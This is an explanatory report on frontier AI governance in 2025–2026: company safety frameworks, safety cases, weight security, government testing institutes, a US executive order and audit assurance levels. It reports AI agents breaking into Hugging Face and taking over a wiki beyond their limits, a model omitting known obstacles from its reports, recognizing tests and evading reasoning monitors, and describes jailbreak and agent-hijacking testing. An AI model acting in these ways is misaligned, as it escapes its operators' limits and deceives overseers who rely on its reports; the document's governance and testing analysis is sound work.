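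METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR, explains that one aim was to create urgency inside companies. If a company has publicly said that training a certain kind of model is unsafe without a certain protection, it has a strong reason to get that protection ready in time.

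At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR could find only twelve published frameworks. Nine of these included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so nobody could compel the remaining companies to publish.

The three leading developers set similar thresholds for biological weapons, but they measure from different starting points. Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI asks whether it gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with the harm expected without generative AI.

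A company's estimate of a model's risk depends heavily on the baseline it uses for comparison. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely than the best rival model does. No single release looks alarming compared with rivals, but after ten such releases an attack is about 2.6 times as likely (1.1¹⁰). Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would show the whole increase. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that several companies nevertheless measure risk relative to their competitors.

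**OpenAI** loosened its rules in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the framework, choosing to address it through its terms of service and monitoring after release. A year later, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covered manipulation again, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

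After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its rules for models still in development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved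 from research to internal use, and another before it moved to outside users, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

**Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic gave up this unconditional promise in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

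Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For a model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers could not use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

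The same revision also requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports explaining why it considers its models' risks acceptable, and a roadmap of safety goals against which it grades itself. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It then revised the policy four more times by July.

At least one threshold is now fairly exact. Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a measure of capability normally grows 9-fold each year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year to meet the threshold, not 18-fold.

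### Safety cases

A capability threshold lets a company release a model unless tests show that the model has reached it. A safety case instead requires the company to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used this method, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for the most capable AI models.

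A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe when our staff use it". The company then divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Stelling and colleagues list three common arguments: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that protections would stop it from doing harm, and that it is unlikely to try.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses all three in its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that the developer did not intend. One of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely. A third is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's protections would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

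One weak claim can make the conclusion wrong, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment, and protections would stop the resulting harm 60% of the time. The remaining risk is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. But if the model behaved well in tests because it recognized them, the chance of misalignment might be 20%, and the remaining risk would be 8%. A model that can hide its intentions from testers may also be good at evading monitors. If the protections worked only 20% of the time, the risk would rise to 16%, which is 20 times the original estimate.

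Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its case, that its models might be better at covert action than it believes and might recognize tests more often. It also had Claude review the assessment, which seems odd because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted. A model might find mistakes that people missed, but Anthropic's own policy warns that future AI systems could manipulate the evidence about their safety.

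OpenAI began moving towards safety cases in September. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems change in complex ways as they become more capable.

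### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. METR found commitments to protect weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks.

Developers often describe this protection using five levels that RAND, a US research institute, published in 2024. Each higher level is meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker.

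| Level | Attackers that the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace leading weapons specialists or automate AI research. For models that could help novices make known weapons, it recommends protection only against opportunistic theft. These are recommendations for the industry, so Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 itself before it has a model that calls for it. Its own plan for automated AI research includes ambitious security research projects, with no guarantee that they will succeed.

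Companies can add a new filter quickly, but protecting model weights from theft by a state may require rebuilding much of the system researchers use every day. If companies wait for a test to show that a model needs SL4 protection, they will probably be too late to provide it.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, working with the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and a suggested improvement. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

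They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The largest gap is in governance, which is encouraging because a company can appoint a risk officer without a scientific breakthrough. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable.

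Their main finding is that the frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account. Companies often write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". An outsider can't predict what a company will do under such a rule, or tell afterwards whether it broke the rule.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. The standard is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their rules substantially since the study, so their scores could now be quite different.

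It is harder to score how well companies keep their promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), a record of the company's own progress, reports that on October 6 it completed a goal set for January 2027, which was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public reward programme together. This goal is more specific than most corporate safety promises, and Anthropic described in advance how it would measure success, but the company also chose the goal and graded the result itself.

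### Two models held back

Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. This is a strong example of self-restraint, since no law or official had required it.

Anthropic's framework does not seem to have required the restriction either. The capability thresholds in the July version of its policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems and automated research, but not hacking. The company apparently made a sensible judgement about a danger for which it had no formal threshold. This is good evidence that Anthropic was cautious in April, but weaker evidence that frameworks work.

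We also can't tell from the decision how long Anthropic would have kept access restricted if a rival had sold a similar model to everyone. By September, the public could use Fable 5.1, the filtered version of a newer Mythos. A delay is still valuable if defenders use it to fix their software, and the filters may well be good enough. But Anthropic itself decided when to restrict access and when to widen it.

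OpenAI made a similar decision in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorized tasks and how it described its work to users. OpenAI gave up an improved product because of the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous new ability, and did so while competing fiercely with Anthropic. The loss was limited, however, because GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier and customers could keep using it.

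OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, just before Anthropic's stock-market debut. According to its test report, as quoted by thezvi, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar problem was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI released after rating it High for the ability to improve AI systems.

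GPT-6.2 may still be much better than the version OpenAI shelved. The comparisons that thezvi quotes can't show whether it is, because they are with GPT-6 Astra. Both episodes are also subject to selection bias, since the public hears about the models that companies hold back but rarely about the internal arguments that ended in a release.

### Can a company bind itself?

The main objection to safety frameworks is that a company can rewrite its rules as soon as they become burdensome. OpenAI's 2025 revision explicitly allowed the company to change its own decision in response to a rival's release. Anthropic's 2026 revision went further, making competition a reason to give up the company's unconditional promise.

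Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument has some force, because a catastrophe would be just as bad if a competitor caused it. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and each is likely to see itself as the careful one.

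GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, judges in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about these limits is better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not follow in practice. It also worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, because the revision makes Anthropic's intentions clearer but weakens the pressure the original promise was meant to create.

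Companies sometimes slow development despite competition. In late November, shortly after its stock-market debut, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called this a precaution to improve weight security and alignment standards, and said that no incident had caused it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that days earlier the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had criticized the company for racing to build AI that can build itself.

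Defenders of frameworks point to three forces that could make a company keep its promises. One is reputation. Customers, employees and investors may punish a broken promise, but only if they hear about it. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). In one case, its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it, and later said it did not amount to a security incident. The company has since started publishing regular reports on such behaviour.

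A board can also overrule managers who want to release a model too early. At OpenAI, the oversight committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which should make it less sensitive to sales. But boards still depend on what managers tell them, and most of the twelve frameworks lack an internal auditor who could check this.

The law is potentially the strongest of the three. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers. OpenAI treats its Frontier Governance Framework as the one California requires, and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. It may therefore be able to weaken the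 Preparedness Framework without violating the one the law requires.

Both companies now ask for rules that would bind their rivals too. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies don't lose business. In its policy, Anthropic proposes that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

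## What happens when a government institute tests a model?

Before some releases, a government institute tests the model as well. The two best-known institutes are CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both founded in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. They test a model only if its developer agrees. In return, they offer the developer knowledge it can't easily get by hiring, such as what intelligence agencies know about weapons programmes or foreign hackers.

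### From agreement to report

The process starts with a written agreement. In August 2024, the American institute, which is part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, NIST, signed separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that NIST would not share the memoranda, citing "commercial sensitivities". Outsiders therefore couldn't check how early the access had to come, or whether a company could withhold a particular model.

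Testers then need much more access than a customer gets. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. To test the safeguards themselves, the testers need to see how they work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the British institute that year:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models
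- its internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for misuse
- the option of switching off some protections in order to test others separately

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A real attacker has none of these advantages, so some of the flaws the testers found would be much harder for a criminal to find, and the number of flaws found is a poor guide to the danger. Testing this way is still useful, because a few experts can search in weeks what many attackers might search in a year.

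Some tests happen in secret. NIST's May 2026 press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the newest agreements allow testing in classified environments and that experts from across government can take part. Officials can then use questions based on classified information.

The testers report their findings to the developer, who decides what to fix. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this process, meeting about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again.

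The public learns less from these tests than government and AI companies do. The American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes. But a year later, UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* said the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

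### Flaws that the testers found

The clearest American example is from July 2025, when CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer and browse websites for its user. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent could reach during the session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

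CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following their instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

CAISI's work was impressive, but the flaws were in a product people were already using. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the design, but it attacked the product after its release. The episode is better evidence for continued testing than for testing before release.

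UK AISI's work that summer is better evidence for testing before release. The institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get around a model's rules on many requests. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by changing its policy enforcement or retraining its filters. One set of reports described ways to get harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

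By the end, according to OpenAI, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would set off so many alarms that the company would probably ban them before they finished. OpenAI says UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomes OpenAI's account and credits OpenAI and Anthropic with giving the institute the access it needed. Neither side has said how many of the dozen or so flaws would have survived until release without the institute's help. OpenAI also ran its own testing campaigns, which involved more than 5,000 hours of work.

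Safeguards at other companies have improved too. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Several hours of work would discourage most amateurs, but a professional could do it in a working day, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can share it. The institute still found some weakness of this kind in every system it tested.

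### Measuring the trend

An institute that runs the same tests on many companies' models can also measure how quickly the field is changing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public analysis of this kind. On hacking tasks suitable for an apprentice, models succeeded half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

The institute also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it thought that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it thought that the doubling time since late 2024 had been only 4.7 months, as UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The difference between the two estimates is larger than it looks:

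| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold (2^(12/8)) |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold (2^(12/4.7)) |

Two models released in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. UK AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. The tests cover a narrow set of tasks, so the figures don't apply to everything a hacker does. Still, a government that planned its cyber defences around the November estimate would have had the wrong growth rate within three months.

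### CAISI and UK AISI compared

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Test for national-security risks and act as industry's main contact in government | Study risks to national security, the economy and public safety, and help developers improve security |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Work completed | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models tested by December 2025 |
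| Recent publications | Has stopped publishing its evaluations | Trends report, updates and research |
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, describes CAISI as tiny and says it has lost staff. UK AISI can afford specialist teams that know both biology and how to attack AI models.

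The counts don't show which institute has done more, because UK AISI counts models, while CAISI counts evaluations, including some it did after a model's release. CAISI's total also includes evaluations of models that companies had still not released in May, which suggests that at least some companies bring CAISI in early.

The leading Western developers are American, which gives CAISI an advantage that other institutes can't gain through more funding. A British official who wants to see a new model has to ask a foreign company, and may also depend on what the US government allows.

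### The American institute since 2024

The 2024 agreements followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center kept testing models for roughly the same dangers, namely hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan put the center in charge of evaluating models for national-security risks.

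On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to match the new administration's priorities, so all five leading American developers now had agreements. Anthropic was also fighting the government in court. In March, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons.

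The center's leadership kept changing. In April, the administration appointed Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Burns moved across the country and gave up shares in Anthropic to take the job, but lost it after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November, the head of NIST was also running the center.

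Few people understand frontier models well enough to run such a center, and most of them have worked for a company whose models it tests. The concern about a conflict of interest was reasonable in principle, but a government that rules out everyone with such ties will have trouble finding anyone who can do the work.

The center has also become more secretive. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften or hide findings that embarrass the industry. Others see a chance for the center to gain influence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports, nobody outside government could tell if findings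 had been softened or hidden.

By October the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's preferred term for AI. It has no permanent basis in law. In June a House committee approved a bill that would give it one and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the center. Other bills would go much further by making government review compulsory.

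### The executive order of June 2, 2026

After Anthropic restricted Mythos, President Trump called off the signing of a first order because he didn't want to slow innovation. The order that he did sign, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process with four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
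2. A developer can ask whether a model that it is still working on meets this definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
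4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days also complies with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release, which may be weeks later. Those weeks could be more useful than the government's own tests, because a bank or a hospital can use them to find and fix the holes in its software.

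The order covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as a covered frontier model, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order gives most of the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and requires them only to consult Commerce, which acts through NIST. In a note for clients, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden described the order as a possible foundation for stronger federal oversight and advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

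### What the agencies have done since June

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of August 1, and the White House invited companies to discuss it on August 4. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as measures of what a model could do in an attack. The government has released very little else. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the time that the government would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

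Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither companies nor the government have to publish the results or reveal that a review took place. OpenAI had concluded on its own that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. The public doesn't know whether the NSA agreed, whether the model counted as a covered frontier model, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

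A published list of attack tasks would help attackers, and developers could train their models on it, so there are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers don't depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because nobody can currently tell why one firm gets early access and its competitor doesn't. Both changes seem worthwhile. The extra assessment would take time, but the agencies could still keep the benchmark secret.

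On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents misbehave during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies defined a new kind of incident, the "control incident", in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system is the target. An action doesn't count if an outsider tricked the agent into it. The agencies advise companies to expect that agents will often find gaps in company controls, and to start or resume a run only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the risks.

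The second document, from December 2, concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and messages private. AI developers had recently made discoveries that weakened some of the methods in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the national cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems. This is perhaps the best recent argument for involving the government in these assessments, since a company can't easily judge on its own what such a discovery means for military or intelligence systems.

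### Testing across borders

Institutes in several countries belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested models together, including in a 2025 exercise on AI agents in several languages. These exercises are mostly meant to improve the tests. If two institutes run the same test on the same model and get different results, they learn that the test is unreliable before anyone bases a decision on it.

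In February 2026, UK AISI published the network's account of where its members agree about evaluation and which questions are still open. Testing agents is one of the harder problems in the field. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the final booking is correct, so a tester has to examine every step to catch serious mistakes the agent made along the way.

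Countries also cooperate in pairs. The joint test of o1 was one example, and in May 2026 UK AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work on good testing practice and share research findings. Smaller countries can learn a lot this way about models they couldn't test alone. But sharing methods doesn't give anyone access to a model, and sharing findings only helps if someone already had access.

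### What a company can refuse

UK AISI's ability to test a model before release depends heavily on the developer's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand, though it had been an enthusiastic partner a year earlier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested its systems at various stages of development, and praises governments' expertise in national security. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that later tests can still uncover problems, but that the institute missed the period when Anthropic could fix them before launch.

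Anthropic may not have been entirely free to share the model for testing. Only selected American organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and the US government had used export controls against an earlier Mythos in June. Either way, the world's best-funded testing institute could not examine one of the world's most capable hacking models before its release, and it had no legal power to require access.

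A company can also agree to a test but leave too little time for it. UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted from May to August 2025, long enough to find a flaw, wait for OpenAI to fix it and attack the system again. Testers who get a nearly finished model for a week or two can find flaws, but the developer will struggle to fix fundamental ones before launch.

A company can also release a model despite the findings. UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, and companies have released such systems anyway. That may often have been the right decision, because no safeguard is perfect. No account from the institutes or the companies describes a developer cancelling a release because of what government testers found. The published record is too limited to show whether the institutes never found anything bad enough, or found it and failed to persuade the company.

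### The case for keeping it voluntary

The institutes and the companies defend the arrangement mainly by saying that it gives testers deep access. An official with a court order could demand a copy of a model, but it would be harder to compel a company's engineers to meet testers every week, build special versions for them and explain which part of a safeguard they trust least. A developer that feared punishment for each flaw might give testers only what the law required. OpenAI argues that continuing work of this kind is more valuable than a single test before release. NIST adds that the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with changes in AI, which is difficult for a statute.

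This is a good argument for cooperation but a weaker one against legal powers, because a government can have both. Bank supervisors, for example, often work closely with large banks for years and can also order them to change. Legal powers would matter most with a developer that doesn't want to cooperate, because voluntary agreements can't make it submit to testing, and its models may well be the ones that most need it.

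OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state can fully match its expertise and access. The company says a stronger CAISI should be part of this.

The administration has so far relied more on the companies' own checks. In September, six developers signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing would play if companies hire their own evaluators. The most convincing answer is that the government would do the work private evaluators can't, such as tests based on classified information. An outside auditor could do much of the rest, including checking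 whether a company follows its own safety framework, if the company gives the auditor enough access.

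## Can outside auditors check a developer's claims?

An audit of a company covers more than a test of its model. A tester can measure how often Fable 5.1 refuses to help with an attack, but an auditor can also find out whether Anthropic ran the tests it described, who approved the release, and whether a copy without filters is stored on a poorly protected server. Most outside checks so far have been tests, and even METR's broader review of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied.

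Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) give the most detailed plan for full audits. They want independent experts to use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and to judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The public would get a summary. Several members of the group work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers would also benefit if audits became common.

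### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor can be right about one model and still give a false picture of the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- A developer has many models at once. The auditor may examine the well-behaved public version and never see an internal one with wider permissions.
- The tools and filters around a model can change after the audit.
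- Safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still do the work in pieces when software spreads it over many.
- A company may guard its public product well and its weights badly. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

The auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (such as an agent permanently deleting important files), failures of information security, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. Every incident that involved a frontier system and did serious harm fitted one of the four. The database contains only harms that somebody noticed and reported,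 so this result is only partly reassuring. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

Auditors are most likely to neglect the fourth kind, because California's and New York's frontier laws don't cover it and companies' own policies cover it only in part. An auditor who checked only for compliance with those documents would have little to report about a chatbot that reinforced a vulnerable user's delusions.

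### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this, but they give only rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, with filters on and off; written statements from the company | No sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
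| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, release records, past incidents, staff from several departments | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own release rules | Problems in parts the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, internal safety discussions, a full account of computing use | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
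| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware, surprise inspections by several separate teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The lower two levels are meant to catch mistakes and carelessness, while only the upper two are meant to catch a company that lies. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

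They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, for three reasons. First, an auditor would have to know that nothing important was missing. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and it is hard to prove that nobody has. Careful records of computing use would help by limiting how much a company could hide. If the records explain 97% of the work that a company's chips could have done in a year, a secret training run can have used at most 3%. But if the company's largest known run used 10%, a hidden run could still be up to 30% as large.

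The second difficulty is that the information an auditor most needs is often what a thief or rival would most want. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, could ease this, but they still take too much computing power to use on frontier models. Researchers have run tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

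A company can switch off a filter in seconds, so high assurance needs continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Those dates now look optimistic, since the leading companies have only just begun to let evaluators work inside their offices.

### How far could someone bend the result?

A thorough audit can still be unreliable if the company controls the auditor or the evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

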